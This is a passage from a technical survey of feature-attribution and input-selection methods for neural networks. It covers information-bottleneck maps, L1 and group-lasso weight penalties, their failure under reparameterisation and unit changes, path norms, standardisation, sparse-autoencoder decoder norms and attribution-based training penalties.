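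The method nevertheless found objects well. Schulz and colleagues took as many of the highest-scoring pixels as the object's bounding box contained and measured what share fell inside the box. On the classifier ResNet-50, the share was 0.62, compared with 0.47 for the best of the other methods and 0.37 for integrated gradients. They also guarantee that a region with zero bits is not necessary for the prediction, though the network may still use that region without added noise. If a picture shows two dogs, the method may discard one of them, just as minimum predictive information discards one of two identical inputs.

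*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) aims to score the pixels themselves. Moving the noise to earlier layers fails because the hidden values there are further from the independent normal distribution that the method assumes, and the method overestimates their information. In the paper's example, a broom that the classifier had recognised faded from the map as the noise moved towards the input. Zhang, Li and colleagues instead find the informative values in a deep layer, then search for a mask on the pixels that reproduces them. The resulting scores are for the inputs, but they still depend on the deep layer and therefore on how the network is built.

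Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability*, object that the random noise creates many local minima, so the maps vary between runs, and that changing the weight on the information penalty can change the explanation completely. They also object that information is never negative, so the map cannot show which regions count against a prediction. Their replacement multiplies all the hidden values by one number between 0 and 1 and shrinks the noise to zero. This moves the hidden values along a straight line from zero, as integrated gradients does with a zero baseline. It removes the randomness but makes zero a special point again, which the learned noise had avoided.

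### Successors that train with the noise in place

Like Wu and colleagues, Murphy and Bassett keep the noise in training. They give each input its own small network, which turns the input's value into a noisy message, and a larger network predicts the target from all the messages. They gradually increase the penalty on information during a single training run. This produces a curve for each input showing how much information it supplies at each penalty, so they don't have to choose a single λ. *Information decomposition in complex systems via machine learning* (2023) applies the approach to a logic circuit and to a material under deformation, and *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (2026) places similar bottlenecks on the attention layers of image transformers.

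Learned messages also extend the invariance to nonlinear changes of scale. Minimum predictive information lacks this, because noise of constant size on a logarithmic scale varies in size on the original scale, and a single amplitude cannot match it. A sufficiently flexible message network can undo any invertible rescaling of its input, so the lowest possible risk and the information at that point stay the same. As with the proofs above, this assumes that training finds the minimum, and *The Distributed Information Bottleneck reveals the explanatory structure of complex systems* (2022) acknowledges that the learned messages are not guaranteed to be optimal. Murphy and Bassett also found that their message networks worked poorly on single numbers, so they first converted each value z into a set of sines, sin(ω₁z), sin(ω₂z) and so on. If the frequencies stay fixed, a change of unit changes the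 sines the network learns from.

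## Why L1 penalties on weights fail the reparameterisation test

Minimum predictive information penalises a model for the information it takes from each input. A more common approach penalises the weights attached to each input, and treats an input as irrelevant if training drives those weights to zero. Such penalties are easy to add to a network, but they depend on how the network is parameterised as well as on the function it computes.

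### How a weight penalty selects inputs

The simplest case is the lasso, a linear regression with an L1 penalty. It chooses coefficients βⱼ to minimise

Σ (y − Σⱼ βⱼxⱼ)² + λ · Σⱼ |βⱼ|

where the first sum runs over the data and λ is the price of a coefficient. That price stays the same per unit however small the coefficient becomes. An input that improves the fit too slowly to cover it therefore gets a coefficient of exactly zero. A penalty on squared coefficients rarely produces exact zeros, because its pull fades as a coefficient shrinks.

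In a neural network, each input has one weight for every unit in the first hidden layer. Group L1, or the group lasso, treats these weights as a block. If wⱼ is the list of first-layer weights for input j, and ‖wⱼ‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares, the penalty is

λ · Σⱼ ‖wⱼ‖

Scardapane, Comminiello and colleagues (2016), in *Group Sparse Regularization for Deep Neural Networks*, apply the same penalty to the outgoing weights of hidden units too, so that training removes surplus units along with surplus inputs. Feng and Simon (2017), in *Sparse-Input Neural Networks for High-dimensional Nonparametric Regression and Classification*, combine group L1 with ordinary L1 on the first layer. Their training alternates a normal gradient step with a step that shortens every block. For the group part, the second step is

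wⱼ ← (1 − γλ/‖wⱼ‖) · wⱼ, or zero if the bracket is negative

where γ is the step size. Any block shorter than γλ becomes exactly zero.

*Neural Granger Causality for Nonlinear Time Series* (Tank, Shojaie and colleagues, 2018) uses this idea to find which time series influence which others. In the paper, series j does not Granger-cause series i if the function that predicts i gives the same result whatever the past of j was. Although this definition refers only to the function, the paper uses the network's weights to test for it. It trains a separate network for each target series, with a group penalty on the first-layer weights for each input series, and rules out a link when all the first-layer weights for that input are zero.

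### Penalty, ranking and selected inputs

There are three things an analyst might take from the trained weights: the value of the penalty, the ranking of inputs by weight size, and the set of inputs whose weights are not all zero. In a linear model all three depend only on the function, because a linear function has just one set of coefficients. A hidden layer changes this. These three networks all compute ReLU(x₁) + 2·ReLU(x₂):

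| Network | First-layer L1 norm | Inputs by weight size | Inputs with nonzero weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1·ReLU(x₁) + 1·ReLU(2x₂) | 3 | x₂, x₁ | x₁, x₂ |
| 0.1·ReLU(10x₁) + 10·ReLU(0.2x₂) | 10.2 | x₁, x₂ | x₁, x₂ |
| ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(2x₂) + ReLU(5x₃) − ReLU(5x₃) | 13 | x₃, x₂, x₁ | x₁, x₂, x₃ |

The second network rescales the two units of the first, which changes the penalty and reverses the ranking. The third adds two units that cancel each other, so x₃ gets the largest weights although the output does not depend on it. If we add two units with zero weights to each of the first two networks, all three have the same architecture, so even the weaker form of the invariance fails.

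Reparameterisation affects the set of inputs with nonzero weights least. Rescaling never turns a nonzero weight into zero, so only something like the cancelling pair can change the set. Tank and colleagues acknowledge this case, describing zero weights as sufficient but not necessary for the absence of a link. Feng and Simon rule it out for most networks of tanh units. If every hidden unit has some nonzero incoming weight and no two units are identical up to sign, then two equivalent sets of weights in one architecture differ only by reordering units and flipping signs, neither of which changes the set of inputs.

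### Evading a first-layer penalty

Dividing the first network's first-layer weights by 1,000 and multiplying its output weights by 1,000 leaves the function the same but cuts the L1 norm from 3 to 0.003. A larger factor brings the norm as close to zero as one likes. If a ReLU network has a penalty on its first layer and no constraint on later layers, training can therefore always reduce the penalised loss without changing any predictions, and no network that uses any input minimises that loss. In practice, training stops after a limited number of steps and may never shrink the first-layer weights very far, but then which inputs are selected depends partly on when training stopped.

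*Sparse-Input Neural Network using Group Concave Regularization* (Luo and Halabi, 2023) describes this loophole and closes it with a ridge penalty on the squares of all the weights. Feng and Simon use a ridge penalty on the later layers. If the total penalty is the first-layer L1 norm plus the sum of the squared output weights, the first network has a penalty of 3 + 2 = 5, and the version rescaled by 1,000 has a penalty of about 2 million. The rescaling with the smallest penalty, 4.89, has first-layer weights of about 1.26 and 2. It ranks x₂ first, which matches the function's steeper slope in x₂.

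Once the later layers are penalised or constrained, there is a good argument for trusting the set of selected inputs. Suppose the function does not depend on x₃ but some of its first-layer weights are nonzero. Shrinking all of those weights by 10% is equivalent to shrinking x₃ by 10%, so it lowers the penalty without changing the output. A network with nonzero weights on an unused input therefore cannot be at even a local minimum. Tank and colleagues make a similar point informally when they call the penalty a prior that steers the network towards expressing irrelevance as zero weights.

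*LassoNet* takes another approach. Lemhadri, Ruan and colleagues (2019), in *LassoNet*, add a direct linear connection from each input to the output, with weight θⱼ, and put the L1 penalty on these weights. Each first-layer weight of input j must satisfy

|wⱼₖ| ≤ M · |θⱼ|

so an input whose direct weight is zero drops out of the whole network. Lemhadri and colleagues leave the later layers unpenalised, on the ground that all signals must pass through the first. This controls which inputs can enter, but a ReLU network with two spare hidden units can still evade the penalty. It can shrink every θⱼ and every first-layer weight, enlarge the later weights to compensate, and use the spare units to supply the missing linear part through the identity u = ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u). The function stays the same while the penalty goes towards zero.

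### Which changes each penalty survives

Penalties differ in which weight changes affect them. The table compares four measures of the first-layer weights under changes that keep the function the same.

| Change | L1 | Group L1 | Sum of squares (L2) | Number of nonzero weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder hidden units | same | same | same | same |
| Flip the signs of a tanh unit | same | same | same | same |
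| Rotate a linear hidden layer | changes | same | same | changes |
| Rescale a ReLU unit | changes | changes | changes | same |
| Split a unit into two copies | changes | changes | changes | changes |

Suppose a linear network has two hidden values, x₁ and x₂. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2, and the next layer can undo the rotation, leaving the output unchanged. The L1 norm of the first layer rises from 2 to 2.83, and the number of nonzero weights rises from 2 to 4. The sum of squared weights stays at 2. Group L1 also stays at 2, because the rotation doesn't change the length of each input's block of weights.

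Rotating the inputs can change the group L1 norm. A single hidden unit that reads x₁ with a weight of 1 has a group L1 norm of 1. After the input axes turn by 45 degrees, the unit needs a weight of 0.71 on each new input, and the norm rises to 1.41. Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper (2020) show in *Generalizing Outside the Training Set* that if someone rotates all the inputs and retrains with an L2 penalty on the first layer, the new network makes the same predictions as before, provided the minimum is unique. With an L1 penalty, this is true when the change only permutes the inputs, but not for every rotation.

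A penalty that sums a separate term for each weight cannot be invariant to every reparameterisation and still push weights towards zero. If a hidden unit's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can take any values without affecting the function, so an invariant penalty would have to be the same for all of those values. It would then penalise a weight of zero as much as a weight of 1,000, so it would not push any weight towards zero. The same example applies to group L1 and the number of nonzero weights. To avoid this problem, a penalty has to depend on how later layers use a unit's output.

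### Changing the unit of an input

Penalties on weights also depend on units of measurement, so even the linear lasso fails the test. If a model uses a length in metres and someone converts the data to millimetres, the coefficient that gives the same predictions is 1,000 times smaller, and so is its penalty.

Freijeiro-González, Febrero-Bande and González-Manteiga (2025), in *Guidelines for LASSO and derivatives use under different dependence and scale structures*, give the exact condition for selection when the inputs are uncorrelated. With the squared error averaged over the data, the lasso keeps input j if

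|covariance of xⱼ and y| > λ/2

The covariance grows with the scale of the input. Suppose lung capacity rises by 5 litres per metre of height and falls by 0.03 litres per year of age, with standard deviations of 0.1 metres and 10 years. A change of one standard deviation shifts lung capacity by 0.5 litres for height and 0.3 litres for age, so height matters more by this measure. If we then run the lasso with λ = 0.2, the threshold is 0.1.

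| Input | Coefficient without penalty | Size of covariance | Selected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age in years | −0.03 | 3 | yes |
| Height in metres | 5 | 0.05 | no |
| Height in centimetres | 0.05 | 5 | yes |
| Height in millimetres | 0.005 | 50 | yes |

In metres, the full coefficient for height would add a penalty of 0.2 × 5 = 1 and reduce the average squared error by only 0.25. In millimetres, it would add a penalty of 0.001 for the same reduction. An analyst who recorded height in metres would conclude that only age matters. Freijeiro-González and colleagues warn of the opposite error, in which an irrelevant input gets into the model because its numbers are large.

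Shifting an input's zero point doesn't change the penalty as long as the penalty excludes the intercept or, in a network, the first-layer biases. Rescaling an input changes a network's penalty, just as it changes the lasso's. A ridge penalty on the later layers doesn't prevent this, because rescaling changes only the first-layer weights.

The effect can be large on real data. In *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, Larsson and Wallin (2025) fitted the lasso to four datasets, once after standardising each input and once after dividing each input by its largest absolute value. They chose λ by cross-validation each time, so a badly matched λ does not explain the results. On the triazines dataset, the five inputs with the largest coefficients under standardisation all got coefficients of zero under the other scaling. Of the top five inputs on the other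 three datasets, one dropped out on the first, two on the second and none on the third.

*CausalCompass* (2026), a benchmark for time series, shows a similar sensitivity. On a simulated weather system, Lorenz-96, the best deep-learning method recovered the links almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 100.0 (the chance, in per cent, that a method scores a real link above an absent one). Rescaling every series to run from 0 to 1 left the links unchanged but lowered the best result to 77.1, while standardising the series kept it at 100.0. Each figure is for whichever deep-learning method did best in that condition, and the rescaling also changed the targets, so the figures do not isolate the effect of a first-layer penalty.

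### The penalty as a training tool

A defender of L1 can reply that the penalty is meant to prevent overfitting and produce a simpler model, not to score attributions, so it no more needs to be invariant than a learning rate does. This is a good reply when the analyst discards the weights after training and scores the inputs with a method that depends only on the function the model computes, such as integrated gradients. It also largely works when the analyst uses only the set of selected inputs, provided that the later layers carry a penalty and training has reached a minimum.

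The reply fails when someone treats the size of the weights as the strength of an influence. Tank and colleagues do this in an analysis of 54 recordings of joint angles and body positions in human motion. They draw a graph of the body in which each link's strength is the norm of the corresponding input weights, divided by the largest norm for the same target. Their network is an LSTM, a recurrent network whose gates prevent the exact rescaling that ReLU units allow. But angles and positions have different units, so unless the recordings were first put on a common scale, the relative strengths still depend partly on the choice of units.

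The reply also does not answer the objection about units. In the lung example, the choice between metres and millimetres determines whether the trained model uses height. Even a perfectly invariant score would correctly assign zero to height for the model trained on metres, because that model ignores height. The arbitrary choice of unit has already affected the model, and no later step can remove that effect.

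*Jacobian Regularizer-based Neural Granger Causality* (Zhou, Bai and colleagues, 2024) applies a sparsity penalty to the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs, rather than to the weights, and uses the same derivatives as scores after training. Like the gradient itself, this penalty is implementation invariant, so rescaling hidden units cannot reduce it, but it does depend on the units of the inputs. One of the paper's experiments supports the use of penalties in training. On simulated brain scans, scores taken from the derivatives of the same network had an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.749 when it was trained with the penalty and 0.266 when it was trained without it.

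### How well the penalties find relevant inputs

Weight penalties often find the right inputs in simulations, even though they fail the invariance test. Tank and colleagues tested their method on Lorenz-96 with 500 or 1,000 time steps. Networks with one hidden layer had an AUROC between 86.5% and 99.1%, and did better with more data. In a further test on 20 series, letting the network look back 20 steps instead of 5 lowered the AUROC for group L1 from 89.2% to 84.2%, while a version that penalises older values more heavily stayed near 94%.

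Zhou, Bai and colleagues compared first-layer penalties with their derivative penalty on several benchmarks. The table gives AUROC, where 0.5 is random guessing. The last three rows come from CausalTime, a benchmark built from real recordings.

| Data | First-layer penalty | Derivative penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 100 simulated linear series | 0.940 | 0.984 |
| Lorenz-96, strongly chaotic | 0.984 | 0.992 |
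| Simulated brain scans | 0.875 | 0.898 |
| Simulated gene networks (five datasets) | 0.506 to 0.644 | 0.560 to 0.678 |
| Air quality | 0.717 | 0.928 |
| Traffic | 0.603 | 0.729 |
| Medical records | 0.574 | 0.754 |

The derivative penalty did better in every comparison, with the largest margin on CausalTime. But the method that used it also had a different architecture, with one network for all the targets, so invariance to reparameterisation may not be the reason it did better. Both methods did poorly on the gene networks, and Zhou, Bai and colleagues attribute this to too few observations.

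The first-layer penalty can fail completely on short series. In *SC3D* (2026), the one-hidden-layer version of neural Granger causality had an AUROC of exactly 0.500 on Lorenz-96 with 20 series and 200 time steps, with no variation across runs. This would happen if every possible link had the same score, for example because the penalty had removed them all.

Luo and Halabi tested more directly whether the selected inputs are the right ones, using data without a time order. They simulated a target that depended on four inputs, and trained networks with group L1 and with concave penalties, which stop increasing once a block of weights is large enough. With 20 inputs and 300 examples, group L1 selected 87% of the irrelevant inputs, compared with about 2% for the concave penalties. With 500 examples, the group L1 figure rose to 96%. With 1,000 inputs, group L1 selected 24% of the irrelevant inputs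 and missed 29% of the relevant ones, while the concave penalties selected almost none of the irrelevant inputs and missed 6% to 7% of the relevant ones.

Luo and Halabi's explanation is that L1 shrinks the weights of useful inputs too much, and the network uses irrelevant inputs to compensate. This problem is separate from invariance, since the concave penalties also apply to first-layer weights and also change when a unit is rescaled. *LassoNet* did better in a small test. Lemhadri and colleagues added 13 columns of random noise to the 13 inputs of a Boston house-price dataset. The error on new data was lowest when LassoNet selected 13 inputs, 12 of which were real.

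The theoretical guarantees are limited. The lasso recovers the right inputs only under strict conditions, which often fail when inputs are strongly correlated. Freijeiro-González and colleagues note that it then tends to keep some of the correlated inputs at random and drop the rest. Feng and Simon prove that the first-layer weights of irrelevant inputs shrink towards zero as the data grow, but they assume that training finds the global minimum and that the later weights stay within a fixed bound. For time series, *Mask2Cause* (2026) reports no known neural Granger method with a proven guarantee of recovering the right links from a finite sample when it uses regularisation and a cut-off.

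## Ways to make a weight penalty invariant

A penalty on first-layer weights depends both on how the network scales and arranges its hidden units and on the inputs' units of measurement. Most repairs correct only one of these faults, so an analyst may need to combine repairs.

### The smallest penalty over equivalent weights

One repair assigns each function the smallest penalty that any equivalent set of weights would incur. Ongie and Parhi (2026), in *Representation Costs in Data Science*, call this the function's representation cost:

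R(f) = the smallest value of C(θ) over all weights θ that compute f

Here C is an ordinary weight penalty, such as the sum of absolute weights. Any two sets of weights that compute the same function in the same architecture have the same R by definition.

For a single ReLU unit we can work out the cost exactly. Suppose the unit contributes v·ReLU(wx) and the penalty covers both weights. Multiplying w by a positive number a and dividing v by a leaves the function the same, and the L1 cost becomes

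a|w| + |v|/a = (√(a|w|) − √(|v|/a))² + 2√|wv|

The squared term is never negative, and it vanishes when a² = |v|/|w|. The smallest L1 cost is therefore 2√|wv|. Half the sum of squares works the same way:

½(a²w² + v²/a²) = ½(a|w| − |v|/a)² + |wv|

Half the sum of squares reaches its smallest value, |wv|, at the same a. For 3·ReLU(2x), setting both weights to √6 lowers the L1 penalty from 5 to its minimum of 4.90, and half the sum of squares from 6.5 to its minimum of 6. Using more hidden units cannot lower either minimum, because the products wv of the units that are active at large x must still add up to 6.

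The repair works only if the penalty also covers the later layers. If it covers only the first layer, the penalty is a|w|, which can be made arbitrarily close to zero for every function.

Ongie and Parhi point out that minimising prediction error plus C over the weights gives the same result as minimising prediction error plus R over the functions. An ordinary penalty on every layer therefore acts as a penalty on functions, without anyone having to compute R, provided that training reaches the global minimum. Gradient descent may not reach it, and where it ends depends on how the initial weights are scaled. Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval (2026), in *Path-conditioned training*, stress that two equivalent starting points generally lead to different training paths. By choosing a good rescaling at the start, they reached the usual accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 1.5 times fewer epochs.

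With several inputs and one hidden layer, the smallest value of half the sum of squares for a given set of units is

Σₖ |vₖ| · ‖wₖ‖

where ‖wₖ‖ is the length of unit k's list of incoming weights. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, showed that this amounts to an L1 penalty on the outgoing weights once each unit's incoming weights have length 1. *Depth Separation in Norm-Bounded Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2024) proves a version that also penalises the biases. A squared penalty can therefore remove surplus hidden units, as L1 would. It is much weaker at removing inputs. If a unit has a weight of 1 on one input, adding a weight of 0.01 on another raises the length only from 1 to 1.00005, so an input that helps only slightly can stay in the model at almost no cost.

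The representation cost also depends on the architecture. Suppose a signal passes through L weights in a row, and the penalty is the average of their squares. If the product of the weights is p, the smallest possible penalty is |p|^(2/L), which occurs when all the weights have the same absolute value.

| Slope p | 2 layers | 4 layers | 10 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
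| 100 | 100 | 10 | 2.51 |

With two layers, the penalty on a slope of 100 is 10,000 times the penalty on a slope of 0.01. With ten layers it is about 6 times as large, so the penalty comes closer to counting the connections in use. Ongie and Parhi prove that the exponent 2/L, where L is the number of layers, holds for whole ReLU networks. They also show that with more than two layers, and at least two inputs and two outputs, the average of two functions can have a larger penalty than either function.

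Kolb, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Weight Factorization*, use the same arithmetic deliberately. They write each weight as a product of D factors and penalise the average square of the factors, which has the same minima as a penalty of |w|^(2/D) on the original weight. With two factors, this is the L1 penalty in a smooth form that gradient descent handles better. But the penalty is invariant only to rescaling the artificial factors, so rescaling one of the network's own hidden units still changes it.

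For a network that is already trained, Stock, Graham and colleagues (2019), in *Equi-normalization of Neural Networks*, give an algorithm that finds the rescaled weights with the smallest norm. It goes through the layers repeatedly, multiplying each unit's incoming weights by

√(size of outgoing weights / size of incoming weights)

and dividing the outgoing weights by the same number. They prove that it converges to a unique result. Consider two networks from the discussion of L1 penalties, 1·ReLU(x₁) + 1·ReLU(2x₂) and 0.1·ReLU(10x₁) + 10·ReLU(0.2x₂), whose first-layer weights ranked the inputs in opposite orders. After balancing, both have first-layer weights of 1 for x₁ and 1.41 for x₂. But if a network also contains the cancelling pair ReLU(5x₃) − ReLU(5x₃), balancing leaves the pair in place with incoming weights of 2.24, so the unused x₃ still ranks first. Stock and colleagues acknowledge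 that networks can be equivalent in ways that rescaling does not cover.

### Path norms

A penalty can survive rescaling without any minimisation if it multiplies weights together before adding them up. Neyshabur and colleagues proposed such a penalty in 2015. In its L1 form, the path norm is

Σ over all paths from an input to the output of |w₁ · w₂ · … · w_L|

where w₁ to w_L are the weights along the path. Their motivation was that large weights into a unit hardly matter if the weights out of it are small.

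To prove invariance, suppose we multiply a ReLU unit's incoming weights by a and divide its outgoing weights by a. Any path through the unit uses exactly one incoming and one outgoing weight, so its product is multiplied by a · (1/a) = 1 and stays the same. The products for other paths don't change either. If the sum also includes paths that start at biases, the argument still works, because the unit's bias is multiplied by a as well.

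The table compares three measures on networks that all compute ReLU(x₁) + 2·ReLU(x₂). The last column is the representation cost for half the sum of squares.

| Network | First-layer L1 | Path norm | Representation cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1·ReLU(x₁) + 1·ReLU(2x₂) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.1·ReLU(10x₁) + 10·ReLU(0.2x₂) | 10.2 | 3 | 3 |
| ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(2x₂) + ReLU(5x₃) − ReLU(5x₃) | 13 | 13 | 3 |

The path norm is not implementation invariant, because it adds the absolute values of the two cancelling paths, counting them as 10 instead of 0. Refactoring linear layers can also change the path norm. A linear network that computes 2x₁ directly has a path norm of 2, but one that computes (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) has a path norm of 4, half of it from paths that start at x₂, which does not affect the output.

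These failures matter most when someone computes the path norm of an arbitrary network. When the path norm is used as a training penalty, a minimum of the penalized loss cannot contain a cancelling pair, and shifting weight magnitude from the first layer to later ones does not reduce the penalty. The path norm is therefore better for selecting inputs than an L1 penalty on the first layer, though both depend on the inputs' units.

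Neyshabur and colleagues noted that, for any function, a network where each hidden unit feeds only one later unit can achieve the smallest path norm, so their penalty gives no incentive to compute a useful feature once and share it. Zheng, Meng and colleagues (2018), in *Capacity Control of ReLU Neural Networks by Basis-path Norm*, object that the paths are not independent. For example, if two inputs reach two outputs through one unit, any three of the four path products determine the fourth, provided none is zero. Their alternative uses only a set of independent paths.

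Much of the later work concerns training and theory rather than selecting inputs. *Path-SGD* (2015) modified gradient descent to make it invariant to rescaling, and reported better results than ordinary gradient descent on several benchmarks. *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2023) extended the early definitions, which covered only simple networks, to biases, skip connections and max-pooling, but not to attention, so it does not cover transformers. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (2024) builds on the same path products.

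Lebeurrier and colleagues put the number of paths in ResNet-18, an image classifier, at about 10⁵³, but Gonon and colleagues can compute the norm in one forward pass. For the L1 form, they replace every weight with its absolute value and every max-pooling unit with a plain sum, then feed in an input of all ones.

Gonon and colleagues also prove that the output can change by at most the path norm times the largest change in any one input. The path norm is therefore an upper limit on the function's sensitivity to its inputs, but the limit can be very loose. In the table, the output can change by at most 3 times the largest input change, but the third network's path norm is 13. On a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, a bound on test error derived from the path norm was about 30 orders of magnitude too large to match the observed error.

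### Standardising the inputs

The usual remedy for units of measurement is to standardise each input before training. In a linear model, standardising an input with standard deviation sⱼ multiplies its coefficient βⱼ by sⱼ. An L1 penalty on the standardised coefficients is therefore

λ · Σⱼ sⱼ · |βⱼ|

One way is to multiply each coefficient βⱼ in the ordinary penalty by its input's standard deviation sⱼ. Multiplying an input by c multiplies sⱼ by |c| and divides |βⱼ| by |c|, so the penalty stays the same. In the lung-capacity example, the product sⱼ|βⱼ| is 0.5 for height in metres, centimetres or millimetres, and 0.3 for age. With λ = 0.2, the lasso keeps both inputs whichever unit the analyst chooses. In a network, the standard deviations multiply the first-layer weights. Applying this to the path norm gives a penalty that does not change when ReLU units or inputs are rescaled, although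 cancelling units still change it.

The standard deviation of a binary input is √(q − q²), where q is the share of ones. It is 0.5 for a balanced input and about 0.1 when 99% of the values are the same. Larsson and Wallin show that the lasso then shrinks the coefficient of a rare characteristic more than that of a common one with the same effect. The table applies their formula to a binary input that raises the target by exactly 1, with no noise and no correlation with other inputs. The penalty strengths are set so that all three scalings agree on a balanced input.

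| Share of ones | Left as 0 and 1 | Divided by standard deviation | Divided by variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 90% | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 99% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

Dividing by the variance removes the effect of imbalance, but it makes the estimates much noisier for very unbalanced inputs. In the limit of extreme imbalance, the lasso selects such an input almost every time, even if it is irrelevant. Dividing by the variance also loses invariance to the unit. If someone codes the input as 0 and 100 instead of 0 and 1, the variance grows by a factor of 10,000, but the coefficient shrinks only by a factor of 100. The method therefore requires all binary inputs to be coded as 0 and 1, though it doesn't matter which category is coded as 1.

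In a simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 binary inputs, Larsson and Wallin gave 20 inputs the same real effect but different degrees of imbalance. Without scaling, the estimated effect of the input with 99% ones was consistently zero.

When a dataset mixes binary and continuous inputs, the analyst must also decide how large a change in a continuous input is comparable to a binary input switching from 0 to 1. An analyst who standardises the inputs still makes this choice, but implicitly. Larsson and Wallin use two standard deviations but say the choice should be based on knowledge of the data where possible.

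### Decoder norms in sparse autoencoders

The scaling problem also arises when L1 applies to activations instead of weights. A sparse autoencoder is a network that researchers train to describe another network's activations using a small number of features at a time. It approximates an activation vector x by

x̂ = b + Σⱼ zⱼDⱼ

where zⱼ is the activation of feature j, Dⱼ is that feature's direction (its column in the decoder's weight matrix), and b is a constant vector. A common training cost is

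‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σⱼ |zⱼ|

Feature j affects the reconstruction x̂ only through the product zⱼDⱼ. Dividing zⱼ by 1,000 and multiplying Dⱼ by 1,000 therefore leaves x̂ the same but cuts the feature's L1 penalty by a factor of 1,000, even though the feature is no less active in any useful sense. *Saturating Auto-Encoders* (2013) already recommended fixing the decoder weights at unit norm to avoid this problem.

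Fixing every ‖Dⱼ‖ at 1 prevents the evasion because nothing can compensate for a smaller zⱼ. The alternative is to leave the decoder free and weight the cost by its norms:

λ · Σⱼ |zⱼ| · ‖Dⱼ‖

Dividing zⱼ by c and multiplying Dⱼ by c then changes neither the reconstruction nor the penalty. The two remedies assign the same penalty to a given reconstruction, since the weighted penalty equals the plain L1 penalty after rescaling every direction to length 1. They can still train differently, because only one constrains the decoder.

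Fixed norms are common in practice. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) fixes every column at unit norm. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) normalises the columns at every step and replaces the L1 penalty with a hard limit. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) considers L1 and TopK, which keeps only the k largest activations and needs no sparsity penalty. It notes that an L2 penalty on the decoder has no effect when the norms are fixed, so a weight penalty then acts only on the encoder.

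Scale still matters with TopK. Suppose two features have activations of 3 and 2 and k = 1, so the autoencoder keeps the first. If we halve the first feature's activation and double the length of its direction, the activations are 1.5 and 2, and the autoencoder keeps the second. Fixed norms are therefore useful even without an L1 penalty. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) recommends reporting decoder norms and input normalisation whenever comparing autoencoders, and warns that an activation of 1 may represent different amounts in two autoencoders.

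Correcting the norms leaves other problems with L1. With one feature of unit norm, an input of size 1 and λ = 1, the loss is (1 − z)² + z, which is lowest at z = ½. The autoencoder then reconstructs only half the input, although z = 1 would reconstruct it perfectly. This shrinkage depends on the scale of the activations, so for an input of size 10 the best z is 9.5, only 5% below the input. Rescaling a ReLU unit in the network under study can therefore change the features that an autoencoder finds in that layer, because it changes how heavily the loss weights errors in that unit's value. The decoder remedies don't prevent this, since they make the loss invariant only to rescaling inside the autoencoder.

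### Penalising the attribution scores

The most direct repair is to stop penalising weights and penalise a score that already has the desired invariances. Minimum predictive information does this with the information taken from each input. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, do it with expected gradients, the average of integrated gradients over baselines drawn from the data. The training cost is

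prediction error + λ · Ω(φ)

where φ contains the attribution scores for the training examples and Ω is any differentiable penalty on them. The exact scores are both implementation invariant and affine scale invariant, so the penalty is too, and cancelling units do not affect it.

Choosing Ω takes some care. An L1 penalty on the scores does little to make them sparse, because of completeness. If the scores are positive and must add up to 4, then (4, 0) and (2, 2) both have an L1 cost of 4. Erion and colleagues instead reward a high Gini coefficient, the measure of inequality that economists apply to incomes:

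G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |φ̄ᵢ − φ̄ⱼ| / (2n · Σᵢ φ̄ᵢ)

where φ̄ᵢ is the average absolute score of input i and n is the number of inputs. G is ½ for (4, 0) and 0 for (2, 2). Multiplying every score by the same number does not change it.

They tested this penalty on medical records from about 13,000 people, predicting ten-year survival from 35 measurements encoded as 118 inputs. To simulate a shortage of data, they trained three-layer networks on only 100 patients, tuned the penalty strength on another 100 and tested on the rest. They repeated this with 200 random samples. The Gini penalty on expected gradients had a higher average AUROC than every alternative in the table. The t statistic is the average advantage divided by its standard error, so it measures the advantage's reliability rather than its size.

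| Alternative | t statistic for the advantage of the Gini penalty on expected gradients |
|---|---|
| L1 on all weights | 4.3 |
| L1 on first-layer weights | 5.2 |
| L1 and group L1 on first-layer weights | 8.1 |
| L1 on expected gradients | 11.5 |
| Gini penalty on plain gradients | 15.1 |
| L1 on plain gradients | 18.3 |
| No penalty | 22.2 |

The networks were also sparser, but Erion and colleagues measured sparsity by the Gini coefficient of the scores, which their method optimizes. The prediction results are better evidence, but they do not show that invariance caused the improvement. Plain gradients are also implementation invariant, yet Erion and colleagues found that networks trained with either penalty on them predicted no better than networks trained with L1 on the weights. The form of the penalty also matters, since L1 on expected gradients did clearly worse than the Gini penalty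 on the same scores.

Penalties on attributions can reduce accuracy. When Erion and colleagues penalised differences between neighbouring pixels' scores on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 93% to 85%, although the network became much more robust to noisy images. A weaker penalty kept accuracy at 92.5% but improved robustness only modestly.

Such penalties also require a lot of computation, because each training step needs attribution scores. Erion and colleagues use as few as one random baseline per example and rely on the errors averaging out over many steps. Hesse and colleagues avoid the sampling by removing every bias from a ReLU network. Doubling the input then doubles the output, so the gradient is constant along the line from zero to the input, and gradient times input equals integrated gradients with a zero baseline. On ImageNet, removing the biases lowered top-5 accuracy (the share of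 images whose true class is among the network's five highest-scoring classes) from 79.2% to 78.5% for AlexNet and from 92.6% to 91.1% for ResNet-50.

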